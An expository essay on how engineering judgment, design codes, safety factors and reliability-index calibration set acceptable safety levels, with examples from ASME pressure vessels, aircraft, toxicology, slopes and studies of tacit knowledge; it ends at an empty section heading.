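# Professional and engineering judgment as a way of setting acceptable safety levels

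## How safety levels get set without a risk figure

Professional judgment is one of the main ways a society decides how safe its technology has to be. Technical experts decide what is safe enough based on their training, their experience and the accepted practice of their field. Engineering judgment is professional judgment exercised by engineers, who use it to design and inspect structures and to write design codes, the published technical rules that other engineers' designs must meet. Experts set most of today's safety levels this way, usually without starting from a tolerable probability of harm and using it to calculate, for example, how thick the steel must be.

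A compressed-air tank in a car repair shop can kill anyone standing next to it if it bursts. *Compressed Gas and Compressed Air Equipment*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations that was among the US workplace rules in force in July 2026, requires every new tank of this kind to follow the 1968 edition of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code, a design code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Employers meet the legal standard if their tank meets the code and they maintain its drains, gauges and safety valves. The rule gives no figure for the chance that such a tank will burst in a given year, or for how high a chance would be too high.

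The code's statement of purpose gives no risk figure either. In the foreword to ASME's *Rules for Overpressure Protection* (2021), one section of a later edition, the objective is "reasonably certain protection of life and property" and a margin for deterioration that gives the vessel a reasonably long safe life. The foreword does not specify how certain "reasonably certain" is. The committees that write the rules consider the needs of users, manufacturers and inspectors, as well as new designs, new materials and experience. With some exceptions, they do not try to account for how likely a particular fluid or environment is to corrode a particular vessel. ASME attributes this to practical necessity. The committees rely on margins, including safety factors. A safety factor is the ratio of the load a part can bear to the load its designer expects.

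ASME set up the first of those committees in 1911 and issued the first code in 1914. The members are volunteers whom ASME chooses for their expertise. State and local governments in the United States and all the Canadian provinces have since written the code into law, and ASME says it is used in 100 countries. The newest edition dates from 2025, so the federal rule for air tanks is more than half a century behind the profession's current code.

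Committees use judgment when they write the rules, and design engineers use it where the rules leave a gap. ASME warns that the code cannot replace education, experience and engineering judgment. By engineering judgment it means the technical judgments of knowledgeable engineers experienced in applying the code. But an engineer may never use judgment to overrule the committees' mandatory requirements or specific prohibitions. The committees therefore set most of the tank's safety level, though their members will never see the tank.

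Setting a safety level is much harder when no code applies. NASA operates roughly 360 layered steel pressure vessels that fall outside the ASME code, many of them older than the code's rules for that design, according to its *OSMA-Funded Research Provides Improved Methods for Fitness-For-Service Assessments...* (2024). Some of the steels can fracture suddenly at the vessels' operating temperatures. Construction records are missing, some materials are proprietary, and replacing the fleet would cost too much. So NASA's engineers have to work out, for each weld, how large a flaw could be today without growing into a catastrophic crack over a 40-year schedule of pressure cycles.

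They are also putting probabilities on the answer. Riha, Kirby and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Aging Layered Pressure Vessels*, set up the calculation as a contest between two quantities. One is the stress intensity at the tip of a crack, $K_I$, which measures how hard the load is working to extend it. The other is the toughness of the steel, $K_{JC}$, its resistance to that extension. The vessel fails when the first exceeds the second, so the probability of failure is

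$p_f = P(K_{JC} < K_I)$.

The owner of a tank that meets the code doesn't need to use the formula. Using it requires a probability distribution for every uncertain input on either side: the thickness of the layers, the gaps between them, the width of the weld and the stresses left by welding. For the gaps, the team had 139 measurements of how vessels expand under pressure. For thicknesses and weld widths, it used construction records and the opinions of experts in the vessel-making trade, so the analysis still relied partly on professional judgment. The team presented distributions of stress intensity for reference cracks in two vessels from 1963, a step toward ranking the fleet by relative risk.

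### Acceptable risk as a choice between options

*Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission by Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic, Keeney and Derby, treats acceptable-risk problems as decisions between alternatives. The choice depends on which alternatives are available and on what the chooser values and believes. Acceptable risk is the risk that comes with the option people choose as the best available, and no all-purpose number can express it for a whole society. On this account, the question of whether the risk from the repair shop's tank is acceptable has no answer by itself. The framework also appeared in a book, *Acceptable risk* (1981), by Fischhoff and the same colleagues.

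Suppose the shop could buy a tank that meets the code, a tank with a thicker wall at twice the price, or electric tools that need no tank. If the owner picks the ordinary tank because the alternatives cost too much for the little safety they add, its risk is acceptable in that choice. If the price of electric tools then falls by half, the same tank may no longer be acceptable, even though its chance of bursting hasn't changed.

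In the 1980s, in response to a court case over vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) surveyed the risks that Americans face and the standards that various institutions apply to them. It found no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in all cases. The considerations it listed included how certain, severe and reversible the harm is, whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives would bring. Fischhoff (1994), in an article also titled *Acceptable Risk*, took the survey as support for the view that acceptable risk depends on the context of the decision, and suggested that people lose that context so easily that they might do best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

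Fischhoff acknowledged that a fixed number would give designers a clear target. An agency's technical staff could check compliance mechanically, without making a political or ethical decision in each case, and the public could see how well the agency was protecting it without studying the machinery. But a fixed number leaves out how people came to be exposed to the risk. Fischhoff's example was a limit of one in a million on the chance that a person who lives at a plant's boundary for 70 years will die from a particular emission. That limit applies equally to a worker who chose a cheap house near the gate to avoid the commute and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived.

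Fischhoff himself proposed a stricter test than the 1980 definition, under which a technology's risk is acceptable to society only if the benefits outweigh the risks for every member. The best available option overall can still fail that test if, for example, a few people near a plant bear most of the danger. Fischhoff admitted that nobody can interview everyone a technology affects, so someone has to estimate which trade-offs most people would accept. He did not want risk professionals to make that estimate, because he thought they met the public too rarely and lived too differently from it to claim to know what it wants.

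### Three methods and the rules they produce

Fischhoff and colleagues grouped the ways of deciding how safe is safe enough into three methods. In professional judgment, technical experts devise the solution, as they do on ASME's committees. Bootstrapping, the researchers' name for reasoning from precedent, uses the historical record as a guide. For example, an agency might hold a new kind of tank to the level of risk that people have long tolerated from steam boilers. In formal analysis, analysts model the problem and calculate the best decision, for instance by listing every option with its costs, benefits and probabilities. The researchers found that none of the three is always reliable. Each covers some features of the problem and neglects others, and each favours particular interests and solutions. They concluded that the choice of method is itself a political decision, with a message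 about "who should rule and what should matter". In practice the methods overlap, since ASME's committees also use past experience as a form of precedent and the NASA calculation relies partly on expert opinion.

Professional judgment mostly reaches working engineers as rules, which have three sources. Some are unwritten norms that young engineers learn from older ones on the job. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people show in skilled practice but can't fully state. Other rules are in the codes that professions publish. The rest come from governments, which often give a professional code legal force. With the air-tank rule, for example, the government imposes the legal duty, but the content is largely what a committee of engineers settled on in the 1960s, so the line between professional and public standards is rather blurry.

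The rules also differ in what they govern.

- Ethical rules govern conduct. ASME forbids manufacturers to fill in its data forms in a way that implies full compliance with the code when a vessel falls short of it.
- Quality rules govern the organization that does the work. Before a firm can put ASME's certification mark on a pressure-relief device, it needs a quality management system, which ASME has evaluated.
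- Technical rules govern the design itself. Under the federal rule nobody may bury an air tank, or put a valve of any type between the tank and its safety valve.
- Performance rules fix a result and leave the means open. The safety valves on an air tank must keep the pressure from rising more than 10 percent above the tank's maximum allowable working pressure.

The 10 percent rule is a limit on pressure, which an inspector can check with a gauge. It doesn't specify how often a tank will burst when its valves meet that limit, so the rule, like the rest of the system, contains no risk figure.

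### Seven criteria for a good method

Fischhoff and colleagues compared the three methods using seven criteria that a method should meet if it is to guide public policy. Professional judgment, as ASME and the regulators who adopt its code practise it, meets some of these criteria better than others.

1. Comprehensive: weak. The pressure-vessel committees deal with whether the vessel holds its pressure and send users elsewhere for other dangers. Fischhoff and colleagues suspected that training in a discipline may itself narrow what an expert sees, in which case lay people can hold information that the experts lack.
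2. Logically sound: hard to tell. A committee can arrive at a sensible margin without writing down how it traded cost against safety, and then nobody can check whether it made the same trade in the next rule.
3. Practical: strong. A manufacturer can build a tank from the code now, while NASA is still developing the models for its fleet.
4. Open to evaluation: weak. Anyone may ask ASME what an ambiguous rule means, but the committees may not take up a request for the rationale behind a rule.
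5. Politically acceptable: good for as long as people trust the profession. ASME balances its committees between interests and invites public comment on revisions, which helps. It does not settle whether engineers should be making the value judgments inside a safety margin in the first place.
6. Compatible with existing institutions: strong, since legislatures and agencies have built the code into their own rules.
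7. Conducive to learning: mixed. ASME can issue a provisional rule, known as a Code Case, to gain experience with a new material before the material enters the code proper. Governments can waste that learning, as the 1968 edition's long life in federal law suggests.

How much these verdicts matter depends on the criteria a person cares about most, and this largely explains why informed people disagree about professional judgment. Those who would trust experience give most weight to practicality and learning. They think a profession that has built thousands of similar things, and seen some of them fail, knows more than it can put into a formula. Those who want engineers to state the failure probability care more about logic and openness. They argue that without a number, nobody can tell whether a margin is too thin, too thick or inconsistent with other margins. A third group would give the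 public authority over the standard, and its members start from political acceptability. They hold that how much danger people should live with is a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. These positions can be partly combined, since a legislature could set a target probability and leave engineers to meet it by experience.

People disagree about engineering judgment on four questions. The first is how accurate engineers' judgments are when tested against what happens. The second is whether safety margins stay where the experts put them or drift over the years, becoming thinner in some places and thicker in others without anyone deciding that they should. The third is whether the people who write the standards favour their own profession and its clients. The fourth is what judgment can do when a technology is new and there are few past failures to learn from. The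 developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now face that last question.

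## How safety factors and design codes are fixed

A part with a safety factor of 1.5 can bear one and a half times its expected load. Engineers usually apply the factor by dividing the material's strength by it. If a steel breaks at a stress of 70,000 pounds per square inch and the code sets a factor of 4, designers have to keep the stress in a vessel's wall at or below 17,500. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to explain why the factor should be 4 rather than 3, which would save steel, or 6, which would add strength. The people who chose the best-known factors had less evidence than the factors' long use might suggest.

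### What the margin covers

Five things can reduce the margin between strength and expected load. Loads vary, so a storm may bring more snow than the designer allowed for. Materials also vary, and one batch of steel may be weaker than the last. Theory is imperfect because its equations simplify how real joints behave. Workmanship is sometimes poor, and some causes of failure stay unknown until something breaks. A safety factor covers all five with a single number, without specifying how much of the margin is for each.

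Engineers disagree about what they can rely on the safety factor to cover. Muller and Schmid (1978), in *Factor of Safety*, a history of the 1.5 factor in US military aircraft, quote analysts of the early 1930s who thought the extra 50 percent allowed for flaws in materials, approximations in analysis and poor knowledge of the loads. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, reject most of that list. In their view, the factor covers loads beyond the design limit, the bending that such loads cause, and parts that are thinner than the analyst assumed but still within tolerance. It does not cover mistakes in the stress analysis, bad design, natural variation in materials or factory errors, though it may by luck save an aircraft with misdrilled holes. Engineers are supposed to deal with those problems separately, for example by basing the design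 on material strengths that already include a statistical allowance.

Zipay and colleagues have met many competent analysts who believe otherwise, and suspect this is because engineers often learn about the factor on the job rather than at university. The confusion could be dangerous because an analyst may rely on the margin to make up for a rough model while the factory relies on the same margin to make up for a bad part, leaving little of it for when the aircraft flies into a storm.

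The factor can also overstate the margin when two loads act in opposite directions. Bruce Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell gave an example in a 1980 report for the National Bureau of Standards, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. The weight of a structure squeezes its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch. The design wind pulls there with a stress of 500, which leaves a net pull of 100. The material can take a pull of 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But a wind load only 20 percent higher would raise the wind's pull to 600 and the net pull to 200, the material's limit. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.

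### Three factors and the evidence behind them

ASME wrote its boiler code in response to explosions. The most notorious, at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people in 1905, and ASME regards it as the failure that proved the need for boiler laws. The early code set a safety factor of 5 on the metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks. ASME lowered this to 4 around mid-century, after trying the lower figure in the Second World War to save steel. Part of the case for lower factors was that the old ones had compensated for what engineers didn't know. Once engineers could calculate the stress at a particular corner or opening, they had less need for a large margin everywhere.

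In 1999 ASME cut the factor again, from 4 to 3.5. The Hendrix Group Reporter's *Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (2000) listed the reasons as half a century of progress in steelmaking, welding, inspection and the understanding of how metal fractures. These are good reasons to think that a new vessel with a factor of 3.5 would be about as safe as an old one with 4, but they don't show how often either would burst.

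For steel that breaks at 70,000 psi, the change raised the permitted stress from 17,500 to 20,000 psi, about 14 percent. The permitted stress did not rise where a separate limit, based on the stress at which metal starts to stretch permanently, was already stricter. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board, which put the usual increase at about 12.5 percent, worried about vessels already in service, which lack the better steel and welding that justified the change. Owners might cite the new figures to justify running an old vessel at higher pressure or keeping one whose walls had worn thin.

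ASME's rules for nuclear components use an even lower factor, 3, but a lower factor doesn't necessarily make a vessel more dangerous. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare link the lower factor to the extensive quality assurance that the same rules require, including design analysis, material tests, fabrication controls and in-service inspections.

The evidence for the aircraft safety factor came from flight tests and was thin. US rules now require designers to multiply an airliner's limit loads, the highest they expect in service, by 1.5. In 1900 Wilbur Wright told his father he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. By the 1920s American designers were working with a nominal factor of 2, but Muller and Schmid describe that figure as more of an opinion, since nobody stopped pilots from going past half the design load. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up so sharply in a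 pursuit plane that the load reached 7.8 times the normal force of gravity. The plane was designed for 8.5, which left a margin of about 9 percent.

In 1930 the US Army Air Corps adopted a new way of calculating the loads on an aircraft's tail and added 50 percent to the result, which was the first official use of a factor of 1.5. Around the same time, a test programme measured the air loads on the tail of a pursuit plane through pull-ups, rolls and dives, and found they were about two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that aircraft needed a factor of 2 and concluded that the design loads should rise. A second report assumed that 1.5 was enough and found the same measurements consistent with that. Muller and Schmid call the support for 1.5 statistically weak. The highest load factor recorded in flight on the same plane would have supported an even lower factor of 1.33.

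In March 1934 the Air Corps made a safety factor of 1.5 a formal requirement, relying more on everyday flying experience than on tests. Pilots were regularly reaching two-thirds of the design load without damaging the structures. F. R. Shanley, who worked on the civil rules, thought the factor's only real significance was that it did not penalize existing aircraft. A. Epstein, who wrote the Air Corps' structural specification in 1936, later said that the factor began as an opinion about what service flying was like. He considered it a coincidence that an aluminium alloy breaks at about 1.5 times the stress at which it starts to stretch permanently, though a popular story derives the factor from this ratio. Muller and Schmid note that the alloy in use at the time would have given a factor of 1.7.

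The evidence for 1.5 is far better now than it was in 1934, because decades of flying have tested it. Zipay and colleagues list airliners that broke up in storms and others that survived loads well past the limit. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes, with forces of up to 5 g, before its captain regained control. Aircraft, pilots and weather forecasts have also improved, so the safety record isn't due to the factor alone.

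Toxicologists use a safety factor of 100 to set the amount of a food additive that people may safely eat every day. They divide the highest dose that did not harm test animals by 100. If that dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day in rats, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 35 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 70 kilograms. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration made the case for the factor in a three-page article in 1954.

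Toxicologists have justified the number in different ways since then. Dourson and Stara (1983) reviewed these explanations, which include the difficulty of estimating how much of a chemical people eat and the chance that chemicals in the diet strengthen each other's effects. They think the reasons come down to two: humans may be more sensitive than the test animals, and some humans are more sensitive than others. From the 1970s on, about two decades after the 100 was introduced, some writers explained it in print as 10 times 10, with one factor of 10 for each reason. This lets a toxicologist replace one of the tens when better data come in.

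### How a committee changes a code

Most engineering factors reach designers through a code committee. The national standard for loads on American buildings is a well-documented case. It was known as A58 until 1985, when the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE) began publishing it as ASCE 7.

Structural failures created pressure to change the safety provisions of design codes. In 1971 an earthquake in San Fernando, California, brought down part of a hospital. In January 1978 the roof of the Hartford Civic Arena in Connecticut collapsed after a storm of snow and freezing rain. Staff of the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), helped investigate these and other disasters. According to Ellingwood's NIST history, *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, the investigations revealed several deficiencies in the safety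 provisions of the time.

Ellingwood took on the job of writing new load rules in 1978, brought Galambos, MacGregor and Cornell to the Bureau for the summer of 1979, and published a report with them in June 1980 proposing the rules. The A58 committee was free to ignore the proposal. The four expected professional organizations and anyone else with a stake to scrutinize it first. A provision would then be drafted and put to a ballot of the committee, whose members came from research, industry, building-code groups, and professional and trade associations.

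An approved standard counts as a consensus in the procedural sense that those affected could comment and the committee treated opposing views fairly. Committee members agree on the text of a rule but may have quite different reasons for accepting it.

The A58 committee adopted the new load factors in the 1982 edition of its standard. Separate committees for steel, concrete, timber and other materials controlled the strength side of the calculation, and each could decide whether to follow. The steel institute published a matching specification in 1986. The International Building Code, the model that many American jurisdictions turn into law, adopted the load rules in its 2000 edition, about 22 years after Ellingwood started.

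The law often lags further behind. The air-tank rule, for example, refers to the 1968 edition. Federal pipeline rules also refer to older editions of ASME's code, and Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) had to examine whether the newer edition offers equivalent safety in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*.

Once a rule is in force, the committee waits for reports from the field, and the next bad failure may start the cycle again. Ellingwood thought this had worked well where technology was stable or changed slowly, because engineers had time to learn. But most of the learning comes from failures. A collapse can show a committee that a rule was too weak, but the committee can tell little about how much spare strength buildings have from the fact that many of them stay up.

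### The reliability index

Under older structural codes, a designer might keep the calculated stress below 60 percent of the stress at which steel yields, a safety factor of 5/3. Ellingwood wrote that nobody knew the risk of failure for such a structure, and that the factor "simply represented a value judgment on the part of the standard-writers". The reliability index, an attempt to improve on this, divides the average margin of strength over load by the standard deviation of that margin.

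Call the strength of a part $R$ and the load on it $Q$, and suppose that they vary independently and that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The part fails if $R - Q$ falls below zero. With averages $\mu_R$ and $\mu_Q$ and standard deviations $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_Q$, the reliability index is

$\beta = \dfrac{\mu_R - \mu_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Q^2}}$

and the failure probability is $p_f = \Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

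Suppose the average load is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the average strength is 150, so that the safety factor is 1.5. If the material is fairly uniform and its strength has a standard deviation of 15, then

$\beta = \dfrac{50}{\sqrt{15^2 + 10^2}} \approx 2.8$

and the failure probability is about 0.3 percent. Now suppose the material is less consistent and the standard deviation of its strength is 30. The averages haven't moved, and the safety factor is still 1.5, but

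$\beta = \dfrac{50}{\sqrt{30^2 + 10^2}} \approx 1.6$

and the failure probability is about 6 percent, roughly twenty times as high. To get back to an index of 2.8 with the less consistent material, the designer would need an average strength of about 188, which is a safety factor of nearly 1.9.

The answer also depends on the shape of the curves. If strength and load follow lognormal distributions, which lean to one side and never go below zero, the 6 percent in the example drops to about 4 percent with the same averages and standard deviations. Engineers rarely have enough data to know which shape is right, especially for the rare weak parts and extreme loads that cause most failures. For this reason, Ellingwood and colleagues used the index mainly to compare designs. They also defined failure broadly, as the point at which a part no longer meets a stated requirement, even if it doesn't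 collapse.

### The same factor with better or worse engineering

Engineers can be uncertain about a material's strength because the material varies, but also because they haven't investigated it thoroughly. Limited investigation is a large part of the problem with slopes and earth dams, where the material is whatever is in the ground. A slope's safety factor is the strength of the soil divided by the stress it has to resist to stay in place. The usual minimum is 1.5, a figure that Karl Terzaghi, a founder of soil mechanics, gave with little explanation in a 1943 textbook. NZGS (2024), New Zealand's society of geotechnical engineers, looked for a mathematical basis in later standards and found none. New targets were based on earlier ones, with adjustments for experience.

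Silva, Lambe and Marr (2008), in *Probability and Risk of Slope Failure*, tried to connect the safety factor to an annual probability of failure. They combined historical records with the quantified judgment of experienced engineers, drawing on more than 75 projects from over four decades of practice, including dams, natural slopes and cut slopes. They sorted the engineering into four levels of quality. At the best level, engineers sample the ground continuously, test undisturbed specimens in a laboratory, have other engineers review the analysis, supervise construction full time and look after the slope afterwards. At the worst level, nobody investigates the ground or does any testing, the analysis uses assumed soil properties, no engineer supervises the work, and an unqualified person occasionally inspects the result.

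At any given safety factor, the probability of failure rises with each step down in engineering quality. A slope with a high factor can therefore be more likely to fail than one with a lower factor, if the high factor comes from guesses about the soil. The probability also depends on the type of soil, even when the engineering is equally good. *SLM and the Probability of Failure of a Tailings Dam*, an article from the mining consultancy SRK, cites work from 1984 in which clay slopes had a significantly higher failure probability than granular soil slopes with the same factor, because the properties of clay vary more.

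The New Zealand engineers used Silva and colleagues' chart in reverse. They started with the highest annual failure probability that published guidance seemed to accept for each level of damage, and read off the safety factor that each level of engineering would need to achieve it. For medium consequences and the best engineering, this gave a factor between 1.0 and 1.2. A slope with a factor of 1.0 is on the point of moving, and designers and builders make mistakes even on good projects, so the engineers raised the minimum to 1.2. They gave no factor for severe consequences and poor engineering. Slopes often fail because of conditions missing from the model, so raising the calculated safety factor helps less and less, and the owner needs to pay for more investigation instead.

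Where the quality of the engineering matched the stakes, the calculation gave factors close to the traditional 1.5. NZGS took this as a sign that long experience had vetted the old number and that experienced engineers instinctively match their effort to the danger. That may well be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chart contains the judgment of engineers who had spent their careers in a profession that used 1.5. NZGS also found that engineers commonly applied the usual factor without considering either uncertainty or consequences, and said that this had left the risk too high on some slopes.

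SRK raises a different objection. The chart deals with one earthen slope at a time, but a dam can fail in ways that have little to do with the strength of its slope. For example, a pipeline along the crest can burst, or a spillway can be too small for the flood. SRK's article promotes a competing method for dams, but the objection is still valid.

### Calibrating a code to a target

Code calibration means choosing a code's factors so that designs made with it come close to a target reliability index. Ordinary designers apply load factors, which increase the loads, and resistance factors, which reduce the strength. They never see the index, because the committee has already done the probability calculations. Ellingwood and colleagues carried out the calibration in four steps.

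1. They took common parts such as beams, columns and walls, designed to the codes of the day, and calculated the reliability index of each from the available statistics on loads and materials.
2. They looked at how the index varied between materials, types of part and combinations of load.
3. They chose a target for each main combination: 3.0 for a building's own weight together with its occupants and contents, or with snow; 2.5 when wind was included; and 1.75 when an earthquake was.
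4. They searched for one set of load factors that would keep designs as close as possible to the targets. Too much strength counted against a set of factors just as heavily as too little.

The best-known rule multiplies a building's own weight by 1.2 and the load from people and contents by 1.6. Suppose a floor beam carries 50 units of each. The factored load is 60 plus 80, or 140. With a resistance factor of 0.9, the beam needs a nominal strength of about 156, an overall safety factor of 1.56. If 80 of the 100 units are the building's own weight, the required strength falls to about 142. Engineers can predict the weight of a floor much better than the weight of a crowd, so the beam with the heavier floor needs less margin, whereas a single safety factor would require the same strength for both.

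Ellingwood and colleagues based the targets in the third step on existing buildings, not on any study of how much risk people are willing to bear. The index for designs under the old codes ranged from 1.5 for some metal parts in tension to over 7 for certain masonry walls, but many common beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0, and the profession generally agreed that such designs were satisfactory. The team therefore chose targets that represented existing practice, and expected the new rules to produce much the same buildings overall. Because earlier committees had picked their factors by judgment, the new targets still partly reflect that judgment.

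There is a sensible argument for calibrating new codes to old designs. Calculated probabilities rest on simplified models and incomplete data, so a target set independently of those designs, such as a failure probability of one in a million, might have led to absurdly heavy or dangerously light buildings. If committees use the same models to assess the old designs and produce the new ones, many of the errors should cancel out. The new code can also remove unintended inconsistencies. But calibration can't show whether the old average level of safety was adequate or wastefully high.

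Taken at face value, with normal distributions, the index of 3.0 for ordinary loads means a failure probability of about 1 in 740, and the 1.75 for earthquakes means about 1 in 25. Ellingwood and colleagues did not claim that real buildings were that much weaker against earthquakes, because the usual calculations might leave out some of a building's strength. They set out four options for the profession: show that the calculations were too pessimistic, show that the safety level for ordinary loads was higher than necessary, explain why lower safety was appropriate for wind and earthquakes, or raise the loads. They saw arguments on each side, decided that the whole profession should debate the matter, and kept the existing levels.

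Current codes distinguish more finely between kinds of failure. For an ordinary building under loads other than earthquakes, ASCE 7 lists a target reliability index over 50 years of 2.5 if a failure would be neither sudden nor widespread, 3.0 if it would be one or the other, and 3.5 if it would be both. The Eurocodes, the European design standards, recommend 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000. The two sets of targets go with different assumptions about loads and strengths, so the higher European figure does not prove that European buildings are safer.

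Besides old buildings, a committee can take its target from professional consensus or from a decision by a legislature or regulator, as Ellingwood wrote in his history for NIST. Once the target is chosen, the rest of the calibration works the same way.

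## The case for experience and tacit knowledge

The engineers who calibrated the new building codes based their targets on structures that the profession already considered satisfactory. Defenders of professional judgment think this was the right approach, because experience had taught engineers more about strength than they could write into a code.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, made the best-known version of this claim in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge too.

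### Which tacit knowledge could be written down

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). One kind, relational tacit knowledge, is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret, don't realize that others need it, or have never noticed that they know it. All of it could in principle go into a manual.

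Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body. Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by steering along a curve whose sharpness is proportional to the angle of lean divided by the square of the speed. The rule is correct, but no rider can calculate it fast enough to use it. Scientists can write such knowledge down, and a machine may be able to use it, but a person still has to practise. An inspector who taps concrete with a hammer and listens for hollow spots has this kind of knowledge.

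Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and people acquire it by living or working in one. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's book, explains that Collins saw individuals as parasites feeding on knowledge located in society. Collins did not think anyone knew how to write this kind of knowledge down. An engineering example might be the shared understanding of how much certainty ASME's phrase "reasonably certain protection" requires, which newcomers pick up from colleagues.

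Relational knowledge is a reason to write better safety codes, but only the other two kinds are a reason to keep relying on the people who have them.

### Copying a laser

Collins began by studying laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. It worked at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had managed much more than half that. It was small and fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how seven British laboratories learned to build the laser and interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Success was easy to recognize because the laser either worked or didn't.

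Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was already considerable. Laboratories learned by visiting or phoning one that had a working laser, or by sending someone to work there. Intermediaries were useful only if they had built a working laser themselves. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one.

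Part of the trouble was that the people who had built working lasers didn't know which details mattered. A visitor to a working laser would have seen a metal frame holding a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. As Collins explained in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the electrode would then be so long that its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working.

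Written instructions could also make a laser look harder to build than it was. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that machinists had to follow them very closely. A laboratory that tried to do so could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The equations gave the ideal shape, but the builders also needed to know how far they could depart from it. Engineers face much the same question when they set a safety margin.

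The study is weaker evidence that some knowledge cannot be put into words. The British universities were competing with each other, and some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. Once someone has noticed that the capacitor's position matters, they can explain it in one sentence. Much of what the laboratories lacked was therefore relational knowledge, which could be put into words but had not been. By the time Collins published, one journal article gave scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, though its scientists had first phoned the article's authors to check the tolerances.

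Some skills have taken much longer to spread. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly vibrations in the crystal die away. No one in the West managed to repeat the measurements until 1999, about twenty years later. Collins attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge.

### Weapons designers and the limits of their programs

Nuclear weapons designers get far less feedback than laser builders, because full tests are rare and expensive. They often have to decide from incomplete evidence whether a design is good enough, which makes their work closer to that of an engineer setting a safety margin. MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories for a 1995 study of these designers, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

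The study starts with Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Some physicists expected its task to be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plans, from autumn 1942, provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000, and many were working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

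By the late 1980s weapon designers were using computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not fully trust them. One said that the programs accounted for 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent. A prediction counted as pretty good if the explosion's measured energy was within 25 percent of it. Designers relied on judgment for the rest, which they described as a feel for what would work, which parts of a program to trust, and how age, temperature or a quirk of manufacture would affect a weapon. One of them tried to put all this into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully, mostly by working alongside senior designers.

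Some of this work involved deciding what was good enough. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some inevitably get nicked or scratched in the factory. Discarding or fully testing every damaged part would have cost far too much, so the factories sent reports to the laboratories, where designers judged which defects mattered. Designers at the Livermore laboratory in California handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

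MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the world could lose the tacit knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or tested them for, say, two generations, people could still build them again, but they would have to reinvent part of the craft because the old drawings would not be enough. Livermore's early history gives this some support. The laboratory opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents, and its first two bombs fizzled the following year, one so weakly that it left its tower standing. But Livermore had deliberately tried a new design instead of copying an old one, and other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded.

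The designers also had an interest in seeming irreplaceable, because some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and add that simpler, heavier weapons may need less judgment than the highly refined ones their interviewees worked on. Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer, publicly disagreed with the laboratory. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, he told Congress that the judgment of experienced designers, together with remanufacture, could keep the stockpile reliable. Both sides relied on judgment but disagreed about whether it needed regular tests to support it.

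Skills can fade in civilian engineering too. *How Engineers Lose Touch*, in Invention & Technology, describes how American engineering schools dropped drawing, workshop practice and factory visits. It argues that this weakened students' intuitive understanding of materials and machines, while computers encouraged the belief that every technical problem was easy to solve.

### How engineers learn by trying things

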